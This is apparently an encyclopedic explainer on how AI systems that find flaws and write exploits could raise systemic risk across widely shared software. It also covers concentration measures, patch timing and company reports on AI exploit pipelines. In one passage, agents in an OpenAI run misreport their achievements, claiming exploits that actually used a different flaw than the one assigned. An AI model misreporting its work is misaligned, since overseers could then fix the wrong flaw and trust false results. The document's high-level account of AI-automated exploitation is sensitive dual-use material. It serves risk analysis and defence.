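# Systemic cyber risk from AI-automated exploitation of widely shared software

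## How one software flaw can put many systems at risk at once

Systemic cyber risk is the danger that one cyberattack or computer failure harms many organisations at the same time. Shared software is a main source of this risk. Banks, hospitals, city governments and small shops run the same operating systems, firewalls and email filters, and programs written by different companies often contain the same free code libraries. A flaw in this software exists in every copy of the affected version, so an attacker who can exploit one copy can often exploit others. AI systems can now find such flaws and write the code to exploit them, which until recently required specialists.

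The idea of systemic risk comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, in which local failures set off others until the whole system was in danger. In that account, losses spread from one bank to the banks that lent to it. Shared software can cause similarly widespread harm even when the victims have no connection to each other. Two organisations on different continents that have never dealt with each other can suffer on the same day because both run the same product.

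### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. Official definitions are often broader. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, many of which also cover weak procedures and controls. The narrower sense matters most for shared risk because different owners run the same code, even though their procedures differ.

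Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) describes a typical case. Cisco's Secure Email Gateway, an appliance that filters a company's mail, mishandled certain attachments. An attacker could email a specially built file through the appliance and then run commands on it with full administrative rights. The mishandling is the vulnerability. The file is an exploit, meaning working code or input that turns a vulnerability into a compromise. Running commands of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network is called remote code execution. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates a flaw, which researchers commonly send to the vendor to help it write a fix.

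A software update that removes the flaw is called a patch. Sometimes owners can also protect their systems manually while they wait for a patch. Owners of Palo Alto Networks firewalls could lower the risk from a flaw that became known in the same week by letting only trusted internal addresses reach the firewall's management page. Cisco had no such workaround for its flaw, so owners had to rely on the patch.

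A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, while an n-day already has one. Criminals broke into Oracle E-Business Suite, a package of business software, at least as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. In September they emailed executives at numerous organisations, claiming to hold their data. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, most often for remote code execution. This count is a minimum because it includes only detected and disclosed attacks.

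Once the vendor publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, meaning that the fix is public but not every owner has installed it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, argues that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than flaws with no published fix, because attackers can use the patch to find the bug. Publishing a fix therefore protects the owners who install it but helps attackers target those who have not.

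Publicly known flaws carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are referring to the same flaw. Cisco's email flaw is CVE-2026-76519. Software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can assign these identifiers within an agreed scope. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, to which it added the Cisco and Palo Alto flaws in October 2026. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and owners have a clear remedy. Scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept does not count as exploitation, but a failed attack does, even one against a decoy machine that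 researchers set up to attract attackers. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone has tried to exploit the flaw, but it does not show how many systems have been compromised.

### How shared software fails together

In the oldest pattern, attackers exploit the same flaw in many copies of a program. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked in security cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003 because of SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). In under ten minutes, Slammer scanned over 90 per cent of the internet and infected essentially every vulnerable machine. The flood of scanning did the damage, as the worm carried no destructive code. Healey cites an estimate that the worms of 1999 to 2004 cost the world more than $250 billion in 2025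 dollars. He places more recent flaws in the same family, including Heartbleed, Log4Shell and MOVEit, each of which led to a wave of intrusions.

In a malicious update attack, the attacker breaks into the vendor and hides hostile code in the product's own update, which customers install because they trust the supplier. The customers' copies need no flaw beforehand, and prompt updating, the best protection against a known flaw, installs the hostile code. Healey cites the attack through the software company SolarWinds as an example of an attack in which one success opens the way to hundreds or thousands of further intrusions.

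A shared service can fail without an attack. If a cloud host or a payment processor stops working, all its customers lose the service at once, whatever software versions they run, and they have nothing to patch. Similarly, Hacker and colleagues write that when hundreds of AI applications depend on one model, a single point of failure can disrupt them all at the same time.

AI that finds flaws and writes exploits is most relevant to the Slammer pattern, because attackers can reuse their work on each new target. The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security) that attackers can spread the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit over everyone they attack with it, whereas a fix often requires many vendors and owners to cooperate.

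### From installed base to compromised systems

A flaw in software that runs on a million machines does not produce a million victims. A simple product shows why:

systems compromised = installed base × share reachable × share in an affected version and configuration × share still unpatched × share attacked × success rate per attack

The installed base is all the systems that run any version of the software. Even these can be hard to count because software is often hidden inside other products, as ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* notes about the web language PHP. Reachable systems are those to which the attacker can send the exploit. For example, if a Palo Alto firewall's management page accepts connections from only a few internal addresses, most outsiders cannot reach it, even if the software is flawed.

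A flaw often exposes fewer systems than headlines suggest, because it affects only certain versions and configurations. Cisco's flaw affected only appliances that ran a scanning component older than a given release and on which the owner had switched on one service and assigned it to a mail policy. Patching then slowly reduces the number of vulnerable systems. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports, using figures CISA took from the telecoms company Verizon, that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

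The systems left after these four factors are the exposed population, meaning those the exploit would work against now. The other two factors depend on the attacker. Spies who want to stay unnoticed may use an exploit against a few targets, while an extortion gang has reason to hit as many as it can before owners patch. Attacks also fail, sometimes because each target needs its own version of the exploit. The security company CrowdStrike found this with the PHP flaws of October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*.

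The table runs the product once. All the numbers are invented, and each percentage applies to the systems left in the row above.

| Factor | Invented value | Systems left |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reachable | 20% | 200,000 |
| In an affected version and configuration | 50% | 100,000 |
| Still unpatched | 40% | 40,000 |
| Attacked | 25% | 10,000 |
| Attack succeeds | 10% | 1,000 |

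One machine in a thousand is compromised. Because the five percentages are multiplied together, doubling each of them would increase the number of compromised systems 32 times, from 1,000 to 32,000. Several modest changes that happen together can therefore matter more than one dramatic change.

The factors are not independent, so multiplying averages for the whole installed base can mislead. Suppose that 40 per cent of all copies are unpatched, but only 10 per cent of the internet-facing ones are, because owners patch those first. The total then drops from 1,000 to 250. The true total can also be higher than the averages suggest, since an owner who leaves a management page open to the internet may also seldom install updates. The total also changes over time. The unpatched share is 100 per cent for a zero-day and falls day by day after a fix comes out, while the attacked share climbs, so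 the number of systems compromised depends heavily on which share changes faster.

Repeated attempts complicate the last row. If each try has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But an exploit that fails because it does not fit the target will usually fail again until someone changes it.

American patching rules now use some of the same quantities. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to rank their patching by whether a system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and what technical impact a break-in would have. The last factor concerns the harm per compromised system, which the product leaves out because it only counts machines. It treats a thousand idle test servers the same as a thousand hospital record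 systems. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the most urgent class, which has a three-day deadline, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

### Why a common cause matters

The expected number of compromises does not measure how likely they are to happen together. If 1,000 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, the expected total is 10, whether or not the compromises share a cause.

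Suppose first that the compromises have independent causes, such as a stolen password in one case and a misconfigured server in another. The yearly total then stays close to 10. It lies between 4 and 16 in about 19 years out of 20, and reaches 30 or more less than once in a million years. Hundreds of compromises on a single day are practically impossible.

Now suppose that the only risk comes from one product that all 1,000 organisations run. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that attackers find a flaw in it and compromise 500 of them in a day. Any one organisation still faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of being compromised (2 per cent times one half), and the expected number compromised each year is still 10. But on average, nothing happens in 49 years out of 50, and 500 organisations are compromised together in the remaining year. Real risk is a mixture of the two cases. Losses that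 tend to occur together because they have a common cause are called correlated losses, and they are harder to quantify than this example suggests.

Whether break-ins happen independently or through a shared product makes no difference to a single firm that looks only at its own chances, but it matters to anyone who must help many victims at once. A company that cleans up after break-ins can staff for 10 cases a year but cannot handle 500 in a morning. A hospital whose systems are down can send patients to its neighbour, unless the neighbour runs the same software. Insurers face what they call accumulation risk, the danger that one event triggers claims from many customers at once. Past experience is also a poor guide. In the shared-product example, the chance of seeing no event in 20 years is about two in three, and the record would then look better than in the independent example. Whether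 deliberately using a mix of products would reduce the danger has long been disputed.

### Where AI could enter the chain

AI could in principle change every factor in the product, and not always in the attacker's favour. The installed base might shrink if people have AI write software on demand for a single user, as Schneier imagines, or grow if AI coding tools keep using the same few libraries. The reachable share would rise if AI agents that had broken into one exposed machine could move on to those behind it. The affected share would rise if AI could adapt an exploit to more versions and settings. If exploits arrived days after a fix instead of months, more machines would still be unpatched, though AI that writes and tests patches could help protect them sooner. Agents working in parallel could attack more of the exposed population without more staff, and could revise an exploit after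 each failure, which would raise the success rate. Faster attacks could also concentrate losses in time, even if the total stayed the same, because compromises once spread over a year of manual work could happen in a single day.

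## Measuring how concentrated software use is

How many systems one exploit can compromise depends first on how many run the same code. Nobody keeps a complete register of the world's software, so researchers work from partial counts. Some count websites or machines that respond over the internet, while others trace which programs contain which libraries or which websites rely on which suppliers. These counts often disagree because they cover different populations and use different units.

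### The concentration index

The concentration index summarises a set of shares in one number. Economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to judge how competitive a market is. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the share of systems that run the first product, s₂ the share that run the second, and so on. If three products run on 70, 20 and 10 per cent of systems, the index is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. This is also the chance that two randomly chosen systems run the same product, since the chance that both run the first is 0.7 × 0.7, and likewise for the other two. Economists often square percentages instead, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and this example scores 5,400. On that scale, Geer, Jardine and Leverett describe a market above 2,500 as very concentrated in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020).

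The reciprocal, 1/H, is the effective number of products, meaning the number of equally popular products that would give the same index. In the example it is 1/0.54, or about 1.9, so the three products provide slightly less variety than two equally popular ones would.

Suppose that the leading product exists in seven versions, each on 10 per cent of systems. If each version needs a different exploit, seven terms of 0.01 replace the single 0.49, and the index falls to 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.12, or about 8.3 effective products. If one exploit works on all seven versions, the relevant figure is still 0.54. An attacker who can easily adapt an exploit to each version therefore faces a more uniform population, even though no owner has changed any software.

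### Counting websites

Web surveys give the most recent shares. Their operators contact many websites and infer the software from each response, for example from a header that names the server program. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026) covers the languages used for the part of a website that runs on the server, and W3Techs' *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2026) breaks down PHP, the most popular of them, by version. W3Techs (2026) and Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) cover web servers, the programs that answer a browser's requests.

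| Software | Shares | Date | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side language | PHP 70.6%, JavaScript 6.9%, Ruby 6.9% | 28 July 2026 | Websites whose language W3Techs knows |
| PHP version | Version 8 62.5%, version 7 29.4%, version 5 8.0% | 4 August 2026 | Websites that use PHP, from W3Techs |
| Web server | Nginx 31.5%, Cloudflare 29.0%, Apache 23.1% | 26 July 2026 | Websites whose web server W3Techs knows |
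| Web server | Nginx 20.4%, OpenResty 8.0% | July 2026 | All sites that answered Netcraft |

W3Techs counts a site that uses two languages or two web servers under both, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. When the shares are rescaled to total 100 per cent, the index for languages is about 0.49, equivalent to two equally popular languages. The index for web servers is about 0.21, equivalent to nearly five equally popular products.

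The result also depends on which websites are counted. On 10 June 2026, W3Techs (2026) reported that PHP was used by 71.1 per cent of all sites but 57.3 per cent of the 1,000 most popular, while JavaScript was used by 6.4 per cent of all sites and 30.5 per cent of the top 1,000. A count that gives every site equal weight therefore overstates how much the busiest sites depend on PHP.

Nginx's share is 11 percentage points lower in Netcraft's survey than in W3Techs' for the same month. Netcraft counts every site that responds. In July it counted about 1.49 billion sites on 305 million domains and 14.8 million computers, or about 100 sites per computer, so a product's share of sites can differ greatly from its share of computers. In Netcraft's *April 2018 web server survey* (2018), Microsoft's server software had the largest share of sites, at 36.9 per cent. It had gained 25 million sites in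 a month while losing 1.4 million domains and 5,360 computers.

Site counts can also swing sharply. Netcraft's *June 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) recorded a loss of 42.9 million sites for OpenResty, a third of its total, and in July the product gained 39.5 million. A few hosting companies with many sites each could cause such a swing, since tens of millions of owners are unlikely to have separately switched away and back. Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, point out that in shared hosting, where many customers' sites run on one server, the provider has more control over the configuration than its customers do. One provider may therefore patch a thousand sites at once or leave them all unpatched.

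The market share of a content management system, which lets people build and edit a website without writing code, depends heavily on which sites are counted. In *Hacking is not random*, Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore took a random sample of 210,496 .com domains in January 2013. WordPress ran on about 6 per cent of them, but on two thirds of the sites found to use one of seven major systems. Either figure could have been reported as WordPress's market share. The index for those seven systems alone is about 0.48. These figures are too old to describe the web of 2026.

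### Scanning the internet

Internet-wide scans count machines, and can include firewalls, mail servers and other equipment that has no website. The companies Censys and Shodan and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation send connection requests to public internet addresses and record the replies, which often give the program's name and version. They repeat their scans regularly, so they can estimate how many machines run an affected version soon after a vendor announces a flaw, as Censys did for the PHP flaw of October 2026.

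Counts from internet scans miss machines behind firewalls. Scanners can try all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older addressing system, but only a tiny fraction of those in its successor, IPv6. They can also miss websites that share an address and respond only to requests that include the site's name. Some networks block known scanners.

Other errors make the count too high. One machine may answer at several addresses, and researchers' decoys look like real targets. Some Linux distributors fix a flaw without changing the version number that the program reports, so patched machines look vulnerable. Often the reply contains no version number. In the 2013 sample of Vasek and colleagues, about a quarter of the WordPress sites (3,425 of 13,101) showed no version number. Even with a correct version number, researchers can seldom tell whether the owner has switched on the feature that contains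 the flaw.

### Libraries inside other software

A scan that identifies a program usually does not reveal the libraries inside it. To find these, researchers build a dependency graph, in which an arrow leads from each package of code to every package it uses. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) built one for npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. It covered 676,539 packages and 4.5 million direct dependencies up to April 2018.

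The paper calculates two numbers for each package. Its reach is the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or through other packages. Its implicit trust is the number of packages it depends on, directly or indirectly. The averages of the two are always equal, because whenever one package depends on another, that adds one to the first package's trust and one to the second's reach. But the average is a poor measure of concentration. The paper compares two six-package graphs with the same average. In one, five packages depend on the sixth, so an attacker who controls the sixth can affect all the others. In the other, no package has a reach of more than three.

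On average, installing an npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions. Some popular packages each had more than 100,000 others that depended on them directly or indirectly. In March 2016, the removal of left-pad, a small utility package, made a large percentage of all packages unavailable because they depended on it. The researchers estimated that vetting about 140 of the more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

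Up to 40 per cent of packages depended on code with at least one publicly known vulnerability. The share that attackers could exploit was probably much smaller, because a program may include a package without running the flawed function or passing outside data to it. Developers can also lock a dependency to one version, so two copies of a program may contain different code. The graph counts packages in the store, so a package with a large reach does not necessarily run on many machines.

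Reach is a better guide for malicious updates. A malicious package can do harm without the application calling any particular function, because npm can run the package's code at installation, and JavaScript gives that code the same privileges as the rest of the application. In July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to release a version of eslint-scope that tried to send users' files to a remote server.

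Another approach is to count the open-source components in finished applications. Bly (2024), in *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study*, announced Census III, a study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science of the most widely used open-source libraries. Wheeler (2024), one of the study's authors, explains in *Now available* that the data come from vendors who look inside applications for these components. The census therefore captures code that an outside scan cannot see, but it undercounts operating-system packages, which many applications also rely on.

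### Shared suppliers

Websites can also depend on the same outside companies. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) examines the 100,000 most popular websites, as ranked by the web-ranking company Alexa, in 2016 and 2020. It covers three services: the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into an address; content delivery networks, which serve copies of its pages from machines near the user; and certificate authorities, which vouch for its identity. It calls a dependency critical if the site has no alternative when the supplier fails.

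In 2020, 89 per cent of the sites had a critical dependency on at least one outside supplier. Four of roughly 10,000 DNS providers were critical to half of the sites, and Cloudflare alone was critical to 23 per cent. Smaller sites had fewer alternatives, and 85 per cent of the whole list depended critically on an outside DNS provider, compared with 28 per cent of the top 100. The measured concentration of content delivery depended on which sites were counted. The three largest content delivery networks covered 56 per cent of the sites that used one but only 18.6 per cent of all sites, because two thirds used none.

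Counting only direct dependencies can miss much of the concentration, because suppliers have suppliers too. Only about 1 per cent of websites depended critically on the DNS provider DNSMadeEasy directly, but DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, also depended on it, which raised the figure to 25 per cent. With such links between certificate authorities and DNS providers included, three DNS providers were critical to 72 per cent of sites instead of 40 per cent.

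DNS use continued to become more concentrated after a well-publicised failure in 2016, when attackers flooded the provider Dyn with traffic and made Netflix, Twitter and many other sites unreachable for hours. By 2020 critical dependence on DNS providers had risen by 4.7 percentage points, and 54 providers served 80 per cent of sites, down from 2,705 in 2016.

Kashaf and colleagues measured from a single location on the US East Coast, examined only the sites' landing pages, and left out the 18 per cent of sites whose DNS arrangements they could not classify. Their figures for certificates probably overstate the danger, because browsers often load a page even when they cannot check that its certificate is still valid. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) extended the analysis beyond a single American viewpoint, and Kashaf, Dou and colleagues (2023)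 measured from four locations in Africa in *A First Look at Third-Party Service Dependencies of Web Services in Africa*.

These studies all estimate how many sites could lose a service at once, not how many an exploit could compromise. For example, the attackers who disabled Dyn did not break into its customers' servers.

Vendor counts mix the two kinds of risk. *Redefining Resilience*, a report by SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, identifies 150 top technology vendors and a group of 15 "heavy hitters" with even larger shares. It ranks them by detectable market share, which favours products outsiders can observe. A vendor count also groups all of a company's products together, although a flaw in its email software may not exist in its database. Such a list is more useful for finding companies whose failure would affect many customers than for estimating how many machines one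 exploit could reach.

### Why market share is only an upper bound

A flaw in a product's own code can expose at most the systems that run the product, and usually exposes far fewer. In early August 2026, 70.5 per cent of websites used PHP, and 62.5 per cent of those used version 8. A flaw that exists only in version 8 could therefore affect at most 44 per cent of websites. In the concentration index, PHP contributes about 0.50 as a single product but only 0.24 if each major version counts separately. Version 8 itself includes multiple releases, and a flaw may exist in only some of them.

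Copies of the same version can also differ in how vulnerable they are. The people who compile a program can leave out components, so some copies may lack the flawed code. An exploit may work on only one type of processor, as is the case for a Java flaw from autumn 2026. Settings and firewalls reduce exposure further, as with the Cisco and Palo Alto flaws.

These divisions do not always protect owners. An attacker can write an exploit that detects the version and adjusts itself, or attack every copy and accept many failures. Vasek and colleagues note that attackers often try an exploit on any WordPress server, whatever version it reports. Market share then indicates how many machines are attacked, and the finer grouping shows how often those attacks fail.

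The upper bound no longer holds when a flaw is in code that several products share. In the example with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, if the two smaller products contain the same flawed library, the flaw can affect 30 per cent of systems, more than either product's share. If all three contain it, every system could be exposed, although the index for the products is still 0.54. Netcraft counts OpenResty separately from nginx in its web survey, but OpenResty builds on nginx, so a flaw in their common code could affect up to 28 per cent of sites instead of nginx's 20 per cent. Analysts therefore need dependency graphs to correct market shares upwards, and data on versions and configurations to correct them downwards.

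### Whether attackers prefer popular software

Geer and colleagues argue that concentration also affects which products attackers target, how likely attacks are to succeed and how much damage follows. For the first effect, they cite a model by Adam O'Donnell in which two operating systems are equally vulnerable and attackers choose the one that offers the greater reward. In the model, attackers don't write malware for Apple's Mac OS until it has about one sixth of the market.

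Concentration could make a successful attack more or less likely. A large provider can usually afford better defences than its customers, but it attracts more attacks. In an invented example, a provider with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attack has a 63 per cent chance of stopping all of 459 attacks, and a chance below 1 per cent of stopping all of about 4,600. A small firm that would face one attack on its own, with a 75 per cent chance of stopping it, is safer with the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks. The example assumes that a break-in at the provider harms every customer and that attacks are independent. Repeated attempts seldom are independent, so the provider may last much longer.

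Geer and colleagues cite industry data in which the median cost was $77,200 for incidents at a single organisation and $999,500 for those that spread to several. They describe the difference as out of proportion to the number of victims. But in the same data there were eight further victims for each original one, so nine organisations together lost about 13 times as much as a single organisation, or roughly 1.4 times as much each. This rough comparison suggests that the number of victims accounts for most of the extra cost.

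Geer and colleagues chose their cases largely because good data were available, and they acknowledge that the cases do not prove a general rule. They define the concentration index but do not calculate it for any software market, so they do not show how strongly risk rises with concentration.

Vasek and colleagues used a case-control study to test the link between popularity and hacking. This method comes from medicine and compares people who have a disease with people who do not. The cases were hacked .com sites, and the comparison group was the random sample of .com domains. One list of cases contained sites that hosted phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. The other contained sites that secretly redirected visitors who arrived from search engines to unlicensed pharmacies.

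The phishing list included 2,673 sites with WordPress and 8,747 with no content management system, while the comparison group had 13,101 and 190,305. Dividing 2,673/13,101 by 8,747/190,305 gives an odds ratio of 4.4, so the odds of being hacked were 4.4 times as high with WordPress as with no content management system. For Joomla, another popular system, the ratio was 7.1. On the pharmacy list, the ratios were 17 for WordPress and 24 for Joomla. The design gives only relative figures like these, not the share of all WordPress sites that criminals hacked.

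WordPress and Joomla might be easier to break into than other systems, so the researchers also tested the effect of popularity across all the systems, controlling for server type, country and some security practices. Each doubling of the number of servers running a system was associated with 9 per cent higher odds that a site using it appeared on the phishing list. For the pharmacy list the increase was only 2 per cent, which could be chance. At the phishing rate, a system about 1,000 times as common as another would have odds per site only 2.4 times as high. Popular systems therefore have many victims mainly because many sites run them, and attackers' preference for those systems adds a smaller amount.

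The effect is also hard to separate from other causes, because the study covers few systems and the most popular ones let owners install the most add-ons. Each extra add-on raised the odds of a hack by 11 per cent.

Most surprisingly, the study found that each doubling of a WordPress version's popularity went with 20 per cent higher odds of phishing, and that sites with the latest release, 3.5.1, had 2.75 times the odds of appearing on the pharmacy list compared with sites on other known versions. The researchers concluded that attackers prefer the version that most people run. But WordPress released 3.5.1 on 24 January 2013, after both lists had ended, so every hacked site that ran it had changed version since appearing on a list. Some owners may have updated because of the hack, which would make current software look riskier than it was. This problem is less likely to affect the comparison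 between content management systems, because owners seldom switch from one system to another.

A later part of the study followed 44,712 hacked WordPress sites in 2014. Attackers again compromised 17 per cent of the sites whose owners updated after the first hack, compared with 33.5 per cent of those that stayed out of date. Owners who updated may also have taken other precautions, but the result gives no reason to avoid updates.

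Vasek and colleagues argue that attackers prefer popular software because reusing an exploit saves effort, as Schneier describes. Their data date from 2011 to 2014, when writing an exploit for a minor product took skilled people time they could have spent on WordPress. If AI makes those additional exploits quick and easy to write, rare software could lose some of the protection its small market share has given it.

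## How AI shortens the path from flaw to working exploit

To produce a new exploit, an attacker must choose code to examine, find a possible flaw, confirm it is real, write code that exploits it, and make that code work on other people's machines. Specialists often spent days or weeks on one exploit. By late 2026, AI systems could do most of this work in hours or days, though people still picked the software and checked the results.

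The two most detailed accounts come from companies that sell such systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a model that the company gave only to selected partners. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) covers OpenAI's October 2026 search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, using a model that OpenAI released the next month as GPT-6 Cyber.

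### Choosing code and finding possible flaws

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and the company's bug-hunting team Project Zero, found a previously unknown memory flaw in the database SQLite. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server in 2025 with an ordinary model, OpenAI's o3, and no additional tools. Heelan chose the code himself, from a component he was already auditing. The model worked through about 12,000 lines of code, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

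By 2026 the models also chose which code to examine first. In Anthropic's tests, Claude first scored every file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants scores 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet may score 5. Separate agents, each on an isolated machine, then examined different files, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Their instructions were essentially to find a vulnerability. Each agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess.

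OpenAI's agents narrowed the search in a similar way. They started with more than 40 million lines of kernel code and selected the parts that matter for security and that an ordinary user's programs can reach. Enter.co's *OpenAI* puts this selection at 2.8 million lines, or about 7 per cent of the code. A second group of agents searched those lines in 12 hours and returned 2,308 possible flaws.

Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total for all the runs better reflects the cost of finding it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used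 video library, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed.

Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it once did. Carlini and colleagues had the model reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs and search it for flaws, and they found some in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

### Confirming that a flaw is real

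Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm. A testing tool can detect when a program reads or writes memory it should not, so an agent can prove its finding by triggering the error. Logic flaws, such as a login page that accepts the wrong person, are harder to confirm because they break no memory rule and the agent has to work out what the programmer intended.

OpenAI's agents tried to trigger each of the 2,308 possible flaws on isolated virtual machines. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or 75 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3 per cent of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis.

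People still do much of the checking before a report reaches the maintainers. At Anthropic, another agent filters out trivial findings, and then professional reviewers examine the most serious ones. Security engineers also review findings in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme that supports open-source maintainers. Attackers can skip most of this work because they write no reports and need only a working exploit as confirmation.

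### Building the exploit

The largest recent improvement came at this step. Anthropic gave two models the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further cases. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such an attack, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a Firefox user's computer.

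Operating systems have several layers of defence, so one flaw is seldom enough to get through them all. Linux, for example, loads its kernel at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where to write. A second flaw that leaks an address reveals the location. Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen Linux exploits that each combined two to four flaws. Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that make an attack tedious but not impossible may become much weaker, because models get through tedious steps quickly.

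They also gave the model a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complex exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

All these Linux exploits achieve local privilege escalation, which gives someone with a limited account on a machine full control of it. An outsider would first need another way in, such as a stolen password. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but it had not managed to exploit any of them. In FreeBSD, another operating system, however, it found a 17-year-old flaw and within several hours had written an exploit that lets an outsider connect over the internet and take full control of the machine. That target was unusually easy because none of the standard defences protected the flawed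 code.

OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits are also local. The number has risen quickly. The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 such exploits from OpenAI's work in June. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run produced the 948 for $1,213,430, or about $1,280 each, so the cost per exploit fell by almost 60 per cent in three months. The two costs are comparable because the July and October models used the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

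The $1,280 covers use of the model, including unsuccessful searches, but not the salaries of the people who set up the system and reviewed its results. OpenAI compared it with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests have paid for a Linux exploit of this kind, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. At those prices, the 948 exploits would be worth up to $66 million, although no contest would buy so many at full price.

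### Making it reliable and adapting it

An exploit that works once in a laboratory may fail elsewhere, and agents sometimes misreport what they have achieved. In an early OpenAI run, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had gained full control through an unknown flaw instead of the one assigned. Those exploits would still have been useful to an attacker, but a defender might have fixed the wrong flaw and believed the machine was safe. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

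Criminals have also had trouble with AI-written exploits. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but errors in their implementation probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google inferred the use of AI partly from the code, which included an invented severity score. In 2025, much of the AI-generated proof-of-concept code that the security company VulnCheck examined did not work at all, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

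Exploits also depend on the software's build settings. Carlini and colleagues note that compiling the Linux kernel with different settings would probably break the exploits they describe. OpenAI's main run likewise used the latest kernel on one standard desktop system. In a separate campaign against kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for Linux exploits, the same AI system produced 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, which is similar to the cost in the main run. Adapting a finished exploit to another version should usually cost less than building one from scratch, because the attacker already knows the flaw.

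### Why publishing a fix helps attackers

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a patched program can compare them. If the new version rejects messages above a certain length, the old one probably mishandled long messages. An attacker can then study a few changed lines instead of searching millions, and can test ideas on an unpatched copy. For the Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail, Mythos Preview started with only a CVE identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed the flaw.

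Comparing the old and fixed versions of a program to find the flaw is easiest with open-source software, because its developers publish each change. They often publish it before most owners can install the fix, because distributors, such as the companies that package Linux, still have to build and test their own versions. For closed-source software, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which used to require more skill.

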